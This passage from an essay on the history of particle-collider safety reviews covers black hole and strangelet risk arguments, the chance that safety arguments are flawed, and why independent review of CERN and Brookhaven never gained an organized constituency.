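Engelen had a point about ordinary speech. If a danger really is as remote as the pen's fall, "zero" misleads people less than "not quite zero". But the critics were worried about a different kind of risk. Physicists had published theories in which the LHC would routinely make black holes, and the critics wanted to know what those black holes would do next. *Judicial Review* compares the dragons to a tobacco company conceding that a cigarette has some quantum chance of turning into a stick of dynamite, which would be true but have nothing to do with cancer.

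CERN's written assurances grew stronger in 2008 as they moved away from the original calculation. *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) found "no risk of any significance whatsoever". Ellis and colleagues relied on that paper and wrote that black holes "present no conceivable danger". CERN's Scientific Policy Committee then said that the Ellis report provided "proof" of the LHC's safety. The committee's wording rules out even the risk that Giddings and Mangano allowed for but considered insignificant, though the physics was the same.

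John Ellis discussed the choice of words with his colleagues that August, in a talk he said would "provide the ammunition" for convincing others. According to Johnson, Ellis told them about an opinion poll in which most people thought the LHC was not worth the risk, and said he found Richard Posner "really worrying". The listener who praised him for avoiding the word "probability" did so because, he said, critics had taken whatever probability the physicists computed and multiplied it by the number of people alive, then by the number of future people, and if that was not enough, by the number of bacteria.

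Ellis had also been in touch with Martin Rees, who had put the risk from the LHC at no more than one in 50 million, the same bound the CERN theorists gave for RHIC. Ellis obtained a statement in which Rees said he had never made an estimate and did not believe there was any risk. Ellis told the audience that Rees had "gone over to the not-talking-about-probability mode". He was keeping the statement in case the issue came up again.

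Physicists had some reason to fear giving numbers, because readers easily mistake a bound for an estimate. Johnson cites a 2016 analysis by two physicists, apparently unconnected with CERN, of a proposed collider with seven times the LHC's design energy. They calculated a probability of less than 16 percent that at least one black hole would become trapped inside the Earth while the machine was in use. A newspaper could report that as a one-in-six chance of disaster, although the figure is an upper limit on the probability of trapping a black hole, not on the probability of disaster.

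But a number also gives outsiders something to test. Because the RHIC reports included their bounds, Kent could show that the reports' interpretation of them was wrong. Giddings and Mangano's paper contains many calculations, but none produces a probability of disaster that a statistician could compare with a standard of acceptable risk.

### The case that the danger was negligible

Giddings and Mangano gave good reasons to think the danger was negligible. They started with what would have to be true for a black hole from the LHC to be a threat. Gravity would have to become strong at energies the collider can reach, which most physicists consider possible but somewhat unlikely. The black holes would then have to be stable, so both the prediction of Hawking radiation and a more general principle of quantum mechanics would have to be wrong. Under that principle, a heavy object decays into lighter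 ones unless a conserved quantity, such as electric charge, prevents it. A black hole made from ordinary particles has no conserved quantity that ordinary particles lack, so it should last about 10^-27 seconds.

To be dangerous, a stable black hole would also have to lose its electric charge, because the survival of the Earth and the Sun already rules out dangerous charged ones. But the process that would remove the charge rests on the same kind of quantum principles as Hawking radiation. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which black holes lose their charge but Hawking radiation fails.

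They then supposed that it happened anyway, and calculated how fast a stable, neutral black hole would grow. The growth rate depends mainly on the crossover radius, the distance below which extra dimensions make gravity unusually strong. If this radius is below about 20 nanometres (roughly a hundred atoms across), the black hole grows so slowly that the Earth reaches the end of its natural life first.

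With a larger crossover radius, the Earth could have much less time. For a universe with six dimensions in total, their lower limit is in the tens of thousands of years, well below the 300,000 years Johnson gives as the worst case. So for these theories they turned to white dwarfs, which are dense enough to stop a neutral black hole that would fly through the Earth.

In the five-dimensional case, cosmic rays hitting a white dwarf would, within a few thousand years, produce a black hole that stayed trapped inside and soon consumed the star. Astronomers see white dwarfs more than a billion years old, which rules out stable black holes for any crossover radius above about 1.5 nanometres. Below 20 nanometres, black holes would grow too slowly to endanger the Earth, so the two arguments together cover every radius and overlap between 1.5 and 20.

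Neutron stars, which are denser still, provide another check. Even if there were eight or more dimensions, a black hole would destroy a neutron star within about ten million years, and some neutron stars are billions of years old. Giddings and Mangano trusted this check a little less because it depends on what the most energetic cosmic rays are made of and on a flux of neutrinos that nobody had yet measured.

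"Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes" made the assumption least favorable to safety at each uncertain step. It assumed that black holes would grow as fast as possible inside the Earth and as slowly as possible inside a star. It also assumed that cosmic rays are mostly heavy nuclei, which spread their energy over many particles and so make fewer black holes, although the evidence increasingly pointed to protons. A physicist who had checked the analysis could fairly call the danger negligible.

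Mangano came closest to giving a figure for the chance of disaster in a 2008 talk at Oxford, where he mentioned a probability below 10^-40. This was the chance that one particular white dwarf would have survived if the laws of nature allowed dangerous black holes. If the account of black holes in white dwarfs is right, the star's survival is extremely strong evidence against such black holes, but the figure does not include the chance that the account is wrong. Johnson's articles describe the figure correctly in their footnotes but discuss it as if it were the chance of disaster.

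### The chance that the argument is wrong

Three philosophers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute worked out what follows from that omission. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report can give only the probability of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. Let X stand for the catastrophe and A for the argument's being sound, and read the vertical bar as "given". The overall probability is then

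P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

The first term covers the case where the argument is sound, and the second the case where it contains a serious flaw. If there is one chance in 1,000 of a serious flaw and, given such a flaw, one chance in a million of catastrophe, the second term is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000,000, or one in a billion. The overall risk cannot be lower than that, so lowering the argument's own figure from 10^-20 to 10^-40, or even to zero, makes no noticeable difference. With eight billion people alive, a risk of one in a billion corresponds to eight expected deaths.

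Ord and colleagues use a more pessimistic example, in which a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. They assume a one in 1,000 chance that the report is flawed and, if it is, a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

To show that an estimate of one flawed argument in 1,000 is not too pessimistic, they collected error rates from other fields. Journals in a large medical database had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000, and a statistical model suggested that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. About 11 percent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly of rounding or copying. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug 1 to 2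 percent of the time, even though a patient's life may depend on the right one.

Physicists and engineers make serious mistakes too. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars probe because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the reactions of one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Sometimes the underlying theory is at fault. Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactivity was heating it from within.

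These rates are only a rough guide to collider safety. Most come from medicine, and Ord and colleagues accept that the hard sciences may do better. A rounding error also seldom reverses a paper's conclusion. The RHIC reports are more relevant evidence. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the CERN theorists' argument about supernovae. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of being flawed, far larger than the risk it was meant to bound.

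In 2005, five years after RHIC began running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the safety argument that all the experts had missed. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however rare such planets are. After correcting for this effect, Tegmark and Bostrom still estimated the risk at below 10^-12 a year.

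The other known flaws in the collider safety cases were also harmless. This is some evidence that catastrophe is very unlikely even if a safety argument fails, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would have survived to record a flaw that led to catastrophe.

### Is one in a million too low or too high?

The formula's result now depends entirely on P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument fails, and nobody has data on that. Ord and colleagues asked how small this chance would have to be for the LHC's risk to be acceptable. They supposed, for illustration, that society would tolerate up to 1,000 expected deaths, and granted that only one argument in 10,000 as good as CERN's contains a serious error. The chance of catastrophe after such an error would then have to be below 0.15 percent, and they thought it overly bold to assume this without a substantive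 argument.

Putting the chance at one in a million instead of 0.15 percent does not seem all that bold, and it brings the expected toll below one death. A mistake in the work on white dwarfs would not create extra dimensions or stop black holes from evaporating. Ord and colleagues themselves praise Giddings and Mangano for combining several arguments, so that if one fails, the next still rules out part of the risk. But one in a million is also a guess, and the arguments are not fully independent, since those about evaporation and electric charge depend on related physics.

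Ord and colleagues anticipate the objection that a flaw in a risk report might equally mean the risk is lower than reported. This is true for a moderate risk, but when the reported figure is close to zero, almost any correction raises it. They also anticipate the objection that no argument is ever certain, so the doubt can never be removed. They reply that an independent second argument reduces the doubt, and that at some point the remaining doubt is small enough to accept.

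Their own reasoning might also be flawed. Even if there were a 90 percent chance that it was flawed and that reports should be taken at face value, the one-in-a-billion risk in their example would still rise to about one in ten million.

They argued that CERN's report should not be the last word, though they did not claim that the LHC was dangerous. They wanted an interdisciplinary group to continue the work. They also recommended that other people repeat the calculations and that a blue team and a red team criticize each other's work, as Calogero had proposed. Independent review of this kind is meant to lower the chance that a mistake has gone unnoticed, so it is useful even when the reviewers do not believe the LHC could create dangerous black holes and the official probability of disaster is zero.

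### What a review would have to achieve

By a rough calculation, a review is worth its cost even if it reduces the risk only very slightly. Suppose it costs $5 million and a life is worth $10 million, close to the value US agencies use when they weigh small risks to individuals. The lives of 8 billion people are then worth $8 × 10^16. Dividing the review's cost by that total shows that it pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by about 6 in 100 billion, which would save half a life on average.

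If the overall risk is one in a billion, as in the first example, a review has to remove about a sixteenth of it to be worthwhile. It would do so if the reviewers had a one-in-sixteen chance of catching a fatal flaw and the laboratory acted on what they found. If the overall risk is close to 10^-40, no review is worthwhile, because the risk is too small to be worth reducing. Supporters and opponents of a review can therefore agree on the arithmetic and still disagree about whether to hold one, because they estimate the risk differently.

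This calculation leaves out the cost of delay, which could be much higher than the cost of the reviewers. The LHC cost nearly $6 billion to build. If a review delayed it long enough to waste $500 million, the break-even point would rise about a hundredfold, to 6 in a billion, which is more than the entire assumed risk. A review during construction would have avoided most of this cost.

Counting future generations, however, lowers the break-even point to about 5 × 10^-18. This figure rests on Kent's crude estimate that the Earth's destruction would mean the loss of about 10^17 lives, including everyone who might live here over the next billion years. He concedes that counting future people is controversial, partly because it is unclear who suffers the loss when people are never born.

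The reviewers might also change nothing, because the laboratory ignores them or because they repeat the insiders' mistake. If the laboratory would heed only one warning in ten, the review has to be ten times as good at finding flaws. Reviewers could also raise a false alarm and stop a safe experiment. The $10 million figure is meant for small risks to individuals. Multiplying it by the world's population gives several hundred times the world's annual economic output, which nobody could pay.

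A more basic objection is that calculations like this could justify reviewing anything. If the imagined disaster is big enough, even a tiny probability would justify a review. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger persuades his victim to pay by promising an enormous reward, because the victim cannot be certain the promise is false. Johnson makes a similar concession about the argument from error. He writes that if people had to avoid every activity whose safety case might be wrong, they would have to give up all leading-edge experiments and perhaps never leave the house.

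Ord and colleagues consider the case of dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that it will not destroy the world, but no plausible mechanism connects the two, and *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be fatal. The expected losses cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which argues that a larger possible disaster should lower the bar for taking a warning seriously, replies that it matters who is raising the concern. (It adds that the objection hardly applies to AI, where the claimed probabilities are far from tiny.)

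These replies suggest a workable test, which is to require a review when qualified people have described a specific mechanism by which an experiment could cause a catastrophe. The colliders would have met this test, since Wilczek called strangelets a respectable possibility and particle theorists predicted black holes at the LHC in leading journals. Very few other experiments would. But someone would have to decide who is qualified and what counts as a mechanism, and if the laboratory decides, the arrangement is no more independent than before.

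### How people treat dangers without precedent

Part of the difficulty is that the same number can describe very different risks. Kent notes that the CERN theorists' bound for RHIC, 2 × 10^-8, is comparable to a typical American's chance of being killed by a shark in a given year. People calmly accept personal risks of that size, but a strangelet would kill everyone at once. Government regulators take small probabilities more seriously when they judge private companies. According to Johnson, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration often act on a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person.

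Johnson collects psychological research that might explain why a laboratory or a government would dismiss the danger. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can recall examples, and there are no examples of a planet collapsing into a ball small enough to fit under the St. Louis Arch. Johnson calls the scenario so absurd that it is "bad-movie bad". People also give more weight to immediate losses than to distant ones. Cancelling RHIC would have immediately wasted a finished machine, while a strangelet might have taken years to do any damage.

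Experts may not be immune either, and the legal scholars Cass Sunstein and David Dana disagree about this. Sunstein thinks that training largely protects them. Dana replies that these habits of mind are built into everyone, that people rely on them most when a question is very complex, and that experts are more overconfident than laypeople. Research has found no clear difference between groups and individuals in this respect, so appointing a committee does not necessarily help.

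In an insurance experiment that Johnson cites, the researchers concluded that people sometimes treat tiny probabilities of disaster "as worth less than their expected value". They called the response bimodal because some participants would pay nothing to insure against an unlikely loss, while others offered far more than the insurance was worth. Most respondents in the poll that bothered Ellis thought the LHC was not worth the risk, which also suggests that people don't simply ignore small risks. The public seems to have been able to take a strange danger seriously once newspapers had described it.

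These studies did not include laboratory directors or energy secretaries, so they show only that neglect was possible. Some of the physicists resisted it. Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson, who endorsed RHIC, wrote that the word "unlikely", "however many times it is repeated, just isn't enough" to calm fears of total disaster.

Brookhaven commissioned one safety study and CERN two, for risks that both laboratories described as negligible. The low probability made the studies' conclusions easy to accept. A minister or journalist who heard "zero" from the leading experts had little reason to ask who had chosen them. But if the low probability had made independent review a waste of effort, it would have made the laboratories' own studies a waste too.

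## No organized constituency for review

Hardly any of the people who told pollsters that the LHC was not worth the risk asked a parliament, a science ministry or the US Congress to order an outside review. One explanation is that each person had too little at stake to make the effort, while a review threatened a small profession that was already well organized.

### Who would pay and who would gain

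The economist Mancur Olson described the problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If everyone will enjoy a benefit whether or not they helped win it, each person does best by leaving the work to others. A small group can overcome this when each member has a lot to gain. A large group usually fails unless it can offer something that only members get, such as a journal or cheap insurance.

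Each person had only a tiny stake in a collider review. At the break-even point worked out earlier for a $5 million review, the reduction in risk is worth about six hundredths of a cent to each person on Earth. Mailing a letter to Congress in 2008 cost several hundred times as much.

Physicists had far more to lose. According to Johnson, nearly 9,000 of them took part in CERN's experiments, and the laboratory's 2008 budget was over $900 million. A year's delay would therefore have tied up about $100,000 per physicist and held up doctorates and careers. Their professional societies, founded for other reasons, could also represent them with almost no extra effort.

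A review need not have delayed anything, but physicists had reason to worry about what it might recommend. An inspector who finds a weak dam can recommend a thicker wall, but Parson (2007) points out in *The Big One* that the only evident way to limit the risk from colliders is to close down or sharply restrict the research. *Thinking about the indeterminate*, another review of Posner's book, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, mentions the cynical view that scientists prefer "courts" in which they settle their own disputes by the methods they know best.

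The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many, and expected a different kind of politics in each case.

| | Costs fall on a few | Costs fall on many |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits go to a few** | Interest-group politics: two organized sides fight it out | Client politics: the few usually get their way |
| **Benefits go to many** | Entrepreneurial politics: the few usually block the policy, unless someone rouses the public | Majoritarian politics: the policy passes if most people think it worthwhile |

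Collider review belongs in the lower left cell. Wilson thought such policies could pass if a skilled campaigner, whom he called a policy entrepreneur, made the public care. Ralph Nader did this for car safety, which Congress began to regulate in 1966. He could point to crash victims all over the country, and he gained publicity when it emerged that General Motors had hired detectives to investigate his private life.

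Apparently nobody introduced a bill to create Posner's review board, so physicists never had to block it. Olson's account therefore fits the case better than Wilson's, in which a powerful lobby defeats a reform.

### The people who asked

Walter Wagner, who fought both RHIC and the LHC, came closest to being a full-time campaigner. Tan (2008), in a law journal's blog, called him a nuclear physicist, while a headline in The Register called him a botanist. The Register's article, *Botanist sues to stop CERN hurling Earth into parallel universe* (2008), reports that he had majored in biology and minored in physics at Berkeley, spent three years at law school, worked in nuclear medicine and radiation safety, taught grade school and founded a botanical garden in Hawaii. His co-plaintiff, Luis Sancho, was a Spanish science writer whom the Chicago Maroon's *Fermilab cited in suit to freeze Swiss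 accelerator* called a "self-professed time-theory researcher".

Wagner's organization was called Citizens Against the Large Hadron Collider, but Gillmor's order dismissing the case began with the words "Two private individuals". Neither plaintiff had a lawyer. The order lists two government lawyers on the other side, along with a Honolulu law firm and the Atlantic Legal Foundation, a nonprofit that takes up cases about science. When Wagner appealed, the foundation filed a brief for a group of nuclear physicists, including two Nobel laureates. According to its summary, *But the World Might Explode*, the physicists believed that Wagner had misrepresented their earlier brief as support for his side.

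The European opponents had slightly more help. Science 2.0's *Suit Alleges CERN in Violation of Human Rights* reports that physicists, professors and students, mostly from Germany and Austria, wrote the Strasbourg complaint, and that a professor of international law supplied the legal arguments. The complaint relied heavily on the theories of Otto Rössler, a German biochemist, but he was not one of its three principal signatories, according to Science 2.0's *Stop CERN Euro Court Action Slips and Slides Forward*.

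Some of these groups' demands did not depend on Rössler's physics. Swissinfo's *Scientists throw spanner into Big Bang machine* reports their complaint that CERN's risk analysis had not followed standard rules. In March 2010 several groups sent a request to CERN's Council and member states. A post on the blog of the Lifeboat Foundation, a small American organization focused on threats to human survival, says the reply ignored their arguments and repeated that everything was in order. They also appealed to UNESCO, an observer at CERN, which said that it considered the safety report reliable and did not want to interfere. In a later open letter they asked CERN for a "neutral and multidisciplinary risk assessment", which is close to what Calogero and Kent had wanted.

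About a dozen academics argued for outside review over two decades, but they mostly worked separately and proposed different remedies, from red teams to court injunctions. Arvidsson added another proposal in *Safeguarding the Far Future* (2023), a doctoral thesis in law published fifteen years after the LHC started. He would have a reviewer judge how reliable a risk assessment is without ruling on the physics, and he considers giving this role to courts, an existing international organization or a new agency. Universities reward academics for publishing such proposals but not for spending years lobbying for them.

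Richard Posner had the best chance of becoming the entrepreneur Wilson described. Jonathan Wiener (2005), a law professor at Duke, thought Posner's warning especially persuasive because it came from a conservative known for applying economics to law, a school of thought that has often opposed regulation. Posner told an audience at a Washington think tank that global disasters should be discussed in Congress as well as in movie-theater lobbies (Resources for the Future, *Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis*). But campaigning was harder for him than writing a book because he was a sitting federal judge.

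Posner's numbers were also easy to attack. He assumed that RHIC was worth $250 million a year, which left a benefit of $400 million after costs. He then subtracted $500 million for the risk, based on a one-in-ten-million chance of destroying the Earth each year and a loss of $600 trillion. Parson showed that using the CERN theorists' bound instead reduces the $500 million to $10 million, which turns the net loss into a net benefit. Using a more conventional value for a human life would raise the estimated loss, since Posner had counted each life at only $50,000. Parson found the book careless throughout but was persuaded that the risks deserved more serious study.

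### Guilt by association

Physicists found the lawsuits easy to mock. *Law Vs Law*, a post on the physicist's blog Asymptotia, called the Hawaii case "wrong-headed, silly, alarmist nonsense". The astronomer Phil Plait commented there that Sancho could charitably be called a crackpot, which did not necessarily make him wrong but "certainly colors the case", though Plait also thought the claims had been worth investigating. Johnson reports that John Ellis called the LHC's opponents "nuts" and hinted that Wagner was after money, although Wagner had asked for an injunction, not damages. The physicist Brian Cox said that anyone who thought the LHC would destroy the world was "a twat". LHC scientists received death threats, which were much worse than this mockery.

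Rainer Plaga, the astrophysicist who challenged Giddings and Mangano in August 2008, tried hard to keep his distance from all this. He called their paper "excellent", claimed only that it left some risk open, and suggested raising the collider's power in small steps instead of cancelling it. His credentials and courtesy got him a reply from Giddings and Mangano within 19 days, while physicists mostly ignored Rössler.

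In an unfriendly exchange, Giddings and Mangano accused Plaga of misquoting them. He had dropped the word "or" from a sentence, which if anything made their paper look stronger. They did not respond to his argument that black holes smaller than they had assumed might pass through a white dwarf. Johnson suspects that they stopped replying because further debate would have made Plaga look more credible, but they may have thought the point was weak.

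Association with the lawsuits probably hurt the case for independent review more outside physics than within it. People could support review without believing in dangerous black holes, but the lawsuits depended on that belief, and they got the headlines. A member of parliament who had read about the LHC's critics had probably read about Wagner or Rössler, not about Kent's calculations.

### Stop Cassini

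The 1997 campaign against NASA's Cassini probe shows how an existing movement can mobilize against a low-probability risk. Its organizers included peace and anti-nuclear groups that had fought earlier launches of plutonium-powered spacecraft, and the Green Party of Hawaii County sued. The groups already had members, mailing lists and experience of going to court, so opposing one more launch took little extra effort.

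They also had scientists willing to dispute NASA's estimate of about 5,000 deaths from a flyby accident. Johnson reports that the physicist Michio Kaku thought 200,000 was fairer, John Gofman of Berkeley said up to a million, and Ernest Sternglass of Pittsburgh suggested 40 million. The range is so wide that it is hard to trust any of the figures, and Gofman and Sternglass were longtime critics of nuclear power. But newspapers could quote professors on both sides, and readers already feared plutonium.

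The campaign failed to stop Cassini's launch and faded after the probe's flyby of Earth in August 1999. A few weeks later, NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because of mismatched units in its software. In its risk analysis for Cassini, NASA had estimated the chance of a software error sending the probe off course at 3 in a trillion. The loss would have given the protesters a strong argument, but their campaign had already faded.

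Brookhaven provides a closer comparison. The tritium leak of 1997 posed little danger to anyone's health, but the tritium was in the neighbors' groundwater, and Long Island residents, with some celebrity support, campaigned to keep the reactor shut. Bill Richardson, the energy secretary, closed it permanently in November 1999. The laboratory had published its in-house report on strangelets the month before, and Richardson did not ask for a second opinion.

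### No accident to learn from

Many safety reforms follow a disaster. Posner (2006), in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, gives the example of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. If such a tsunami kills 250,000 people once a century, it kills an average of 2,500 a year, and a warning system would have been well worth its moderate cost. The countries around the ocean built one only after the tsunami.

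No one could reform collider safety after a strangelet destroyed the Earth because, as Johnson writes, no one would be around to hold hearings. Wiener (2016) calls this kind of problem the "tragedy of the uncommons" in a paper of that name. In the tragedy of the commons, people overuse a shared resource such as a fishery, but the catch falls year by year and they can learn to set limits. A rare catastrophe may give no warning and allow no second attempt. Wiener adds that people's concern may fail to grow with the number of possible victims, and that the law is a poor deterrent because a court cannot award damages when both sides are dead.

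Wiener also argues that experts worry more than the public about such risks, but less about dangers people know from experience. The colliders fit this pattern poorly because experts on the machines worried less than the people in Ellis's poll, although scholars of risk did worry more than most.

Nine days after the LHC started, a faulty electrical connection released a large amount of liquid helium and tore part of the machine from its anchors in the concrete floor. CERN's engineers had missed a serious fault in their own equipment, which might have prompted questions about what else the laboratory had missed. But the fault had nothing to do with black holes, and it shut the collider down for over a year when public interest was at its height.

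Posner also argues that because politicians serve short terms, they heavily discount disasters that would probably strike after they leave office, such as a slow-growing strangelet. This matters less than it seems to, because an instant catastrophe would leave no voters to punish the politicians who ignored the risk, even if it struck during their terms. Short terms better explain why politicians put off slower problems such as climate change, which will leave survivors who can blame them.

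### The existential-risk organizations

From 2005, a few organizations did work on the risk of human extinction, and their founders knew about the debate over collider safety. Nick Bostrom founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005, the year he and Max Tegmark published a correction to the RHIC safety argument. Martin Rees, who had criticized the RHIC report, co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in 2012. Tegmark helped start the Future of Life Institute in 2014.

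Existential-risk institutes did not campaign for collider review partly because of timing. Only the Oxford institute existed when the LHC was about to start. Three of its philosophers did write *Probing the Improbable*, but by the time the other institutes had staff and money, the collider was running.

The priorities of existential-risk organizations help explain why review had no organized constituency. In July 2008, two months before the LHC started, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute asked participants at a conference to estimate the chance that various dangers would wipe out humanity by 2100. The median answer for superintelligent AI was 5 percent. The list also included wars, pandemics and nanotechnology, but not physics experiments. The Future of Life Institute has concentrated on AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge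 has concentrated on similar subjects and the environment.

Bostrom and Tegmark put the risk from colliders below 10^-12 a year. Over a century, that is several hundred million times smaller than a 5 percent risk. Even the one-in-a-million risk in Ord and colleagues' pessimistic example is 50,000 times smaller than 5 percent. An organization trying to prevent as many deaths as possible would be foolish to spend much of its money on colliders, so the groups best placed to represent everyone's interest in survival had good reason to work on something else.

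Interest in the general problem continued. CSER hosted a public lecture by Wiener, *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, on why societies neglect rare catastrophes. Arvidsson's thesis treats the LHC as a source of lessons for managing other risks, and he says its value does not depend on whether a collider could cause a disaster.

### When diffuse interests win

Environmental law is the obvious objection to Olson's theory. Everyone breathes the air and a limited number of companies pollute it, yet Congress passed the Clean Air Act, and in 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. In a 2005 review, Wiener presented this as a dilemma in which either the theory is wrong or these laws secretly served special interests.

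Chemical companies that could sell substitutes stood to gain from a ban on ozone-depleting products, while nobody stood to make money from a review of the LHC. The ozone campaign also had a measurable harm, since British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and people understood skin cancer.

The campaign to protect the ozone layer also had specialists on its side. The chemists who discovered the danger did not make their living from spray cans, so they could testify against the industry without giving up their own research. Some of the biologists who questioned recombinant DNA in the 1970s put their own work at risk by doing so. In the collider disputes, most of the people with the authority to raise an alarm wanted the machine to run, and nearly all of them believed it was safe.

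Review does not always require a mass movement. A small group of astronomers with a strong interest in a dark sky protested Project West Ford, and their protests probably helped prompt Kennedy's 1963 memorandum. The laboratories could also have arranged an outside review without any public pressure.

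## Fear of setting a precedent

A director who invites outsiders to review one experiment has to consider what will happen when someone raises an alarm about the next one. Taking an alarm seriously might make it look credible. The reviewers might also expect to judge later experiments. If a court or an agency stopped one experiment, anyone with a frightening theory might try to stop another.

Of these fears, the fear of making an alarm seem credible is the easiest to document at Brookhaven. But it cannot explain why both laboratories kept their collider reviews in-house, because it is a reason to hold no review at all. Only the fears of losing control and of endless claims could have given a director a reason to exclude outsiders.

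### What answering cost Brookhaven

On the Monday after the *Sunday Times* story, a reporter called Brookhaven to ask whether the new collider had made a black hole that swallowed John F. Kennedy Jr.'s plane, which had crashed that weekend. Letters and e-mails came from as far away as India and Australia, according to Physics World's *newspaper heightens collider fears*.

In his statement that day, Marburger said that scientists had found no chance of disaster and that he had asked experts for a report on each disaster scenario. *Re* (Held, 1999), a message to a physics mailing list, reproduces an e-mail in which a worried father asked a Brookhaven physicist why the report had been commissioned if there was no chance of disaster. The *Sunday Times* had also treated the panel as a sign of doubt, reporting that Brookhaven had set it up to investigate "whether the project could go disastrously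 wrong".

Marburger wanted the panel to write a rebuttal, but some of the public took its work for an investigation. He told *Newsday* that he had decided several weeks earlier to ask a few leading physicists for a "white paper" on why the wilder speculation was not credible. *First RHIC End-of-Run Party* (1999), from Brookhaven National Laboratory's staff bulletin, calls the panel an "informal committee" and says he wanted a statement of the arguments "that assured that the RHIC experiments would be safe". A popular physics book from the National Academies says he was concerned about the public's reaction to the rumors.

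The damage seems to have been small. The man who wrote to Brookhaven was already frightened, and Marburger told his staff that it "has not been difficult to reassure callers", who then wanted to hear about the science. MSNBC polled its readers on the experiment in September, after Jaffe had described the panel's conclusions to the press. Brant's *MSNBC News on the "Big debate over a 'Little Big Bang'"* reports running totals of 60 percent who thought the risks negligible and 22 percent who found them worrisome. Readers chose whether to vote, so the poll is weak evidence about the wider public, but it does not suggest that appointing a panel had caused a panic.

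### The director's choice

A simple model shows why a director would choose a one-off panel. Suppose that ignoring the alarm costs the laboratory *R* in reputation, and that answering it with a panel costs *c* in credibility. A standing body costs *c* too, but it also takes away some control over later projects. If the director expects *N* more projects, and the body has a chance *q* of holding up each one at a cost of *D*, the three options cost

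- ignoring the alarm: *R*
- a one-off panel: *c*
- a standing body: *c* + *NqD*

The panel always costs the laboratory less than the standing body, and it costs less than silence whenever *c* is less than *R*. *R* was large because newspapers around the world were asking whether RHIC would destroy the Earth. To illustrate the cost of control with invented numbers, if the standing body had a one-in-twenty chance of holding up each of ten later projects, and each delay lost the laboratory $100 million, the standing body would cost an extra $50 million on average.

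None of these drawbacks depends on the probability of catastrophe. A director who thinks the risk is zero will still want the panel, because it protects the laboratory's reputation, and will regard every delay by a standing body as a mistake. A director who thinks the risk is one in a billion will probably make the same choice. Catching a fatal flaw would benefit eight billion people, but the laboratory would bear nearly all the burden of the delay.

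Convening the panel was easy for Brookhaven in other ways. Jaffe, its chairman, told *Newsday* in July that the idea of a strangelet catastrophe was "preposterous", so Marburger had little reason to expect an unwelcome answer. (Jaffe had helped develop the theory of strangelets, so it was natural for him to have an opinion.) The panel did not delay the project either. On August 12, more than six weeks before the panel reported, the Energy Department's science director approved the start of RHIC operations on the grounds that the project had met all its environment, safety and health requirements. The department could still have changed its mind, since high-energy collisions were months away.

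The model leaves out an option the critics would have liked, a one-off panel whose members someone else picks. Marburger could not have created a permanent federal board, but he could have asked the National Academy of Sciences to name four physicists. Their panel would have damaged credibility about as much as his own did, and it would have had no formal control over later projects. It would have carried some risk of an awkward finding about RHIC and made the next request for outsiders harder to refuse. If the panel raised the chance of a standing body by ten percentage points, the precedent would cost $5 million in the invented example. That is less than 1 percent of RHIC's $600 million cost, but much more than the cost of asking four physicists for a report.

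Marburger's panel set a precedent anyway, and in-house panels became the usual response to an alarm. *Law and the end of the world* (Cartlidge, 2010) reports that CERN's director general appointed the 2003 group to prevent a similar reaction to the LHC.

### The committee nobody heard about

An older case fits the model badly. In 1974 the physicists Tsung-Dao Lee and Gian-Carlo Wick suggested that very dense nuclear matter might take an abnormal form, possibly more stable than the ordinary kind. The Bevalac, an accelerator at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California, was just starting to collide nuclei, and physicists hoped to use it to look for this matter. At a conference that year someone asked what would happen if the abnormal matter could grow.

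*Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (Kapusta, 2008) recounts that a visiting physicist mentioned the question at a Berkeley symposium in November 1977. Bernard Harvey, an associate director of the laboratory's nuclear science division, thought it deserved serious consideration and recruited a committee that included himself and Lee. The committee met in January 1978 and, after a day and a half, agreed unanimously that the Bevalac would not make such matter and that experiments with heavy nuclei needed no special precautions. The members relied partly on theory and partly on the survival of the Moon, as the RHIC panel did two decades later.

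There was no public outcry, so Harvey would have lost almost nothing by staying silent. He seems to have convened the committee because he wanted to know the answer, a motive the model doesn't include. The committee was in-house, but it met before the Bevalac accelerated its heaviest nuclei.

The private Bevalac review produced a one-page report that never circulated widely. When Kapusta later asked the laboratory for a copy, the director's office could not find one. A private review avoids lending credibility to an alarm only while it stays private. In 1993 *Physics Today* published an article on the Bevalac by Subal Das Gupta and Gary Westfall. In a paragraph Kapusta had drafted, they wrote that physicists had met "behind closed doors" to decide whether to abort the experiments, and that "fortunately no such disaster has yet occurred". The next year the FBI put Das Gupta and Westfall on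 a watch list of possible targets of the Unabomber, who was mailing bombs to scientists. Kapusta attributes this to the article. Neither received a bomb, and their names did not turn up in the bomber's papers.

### Losing control of the next project

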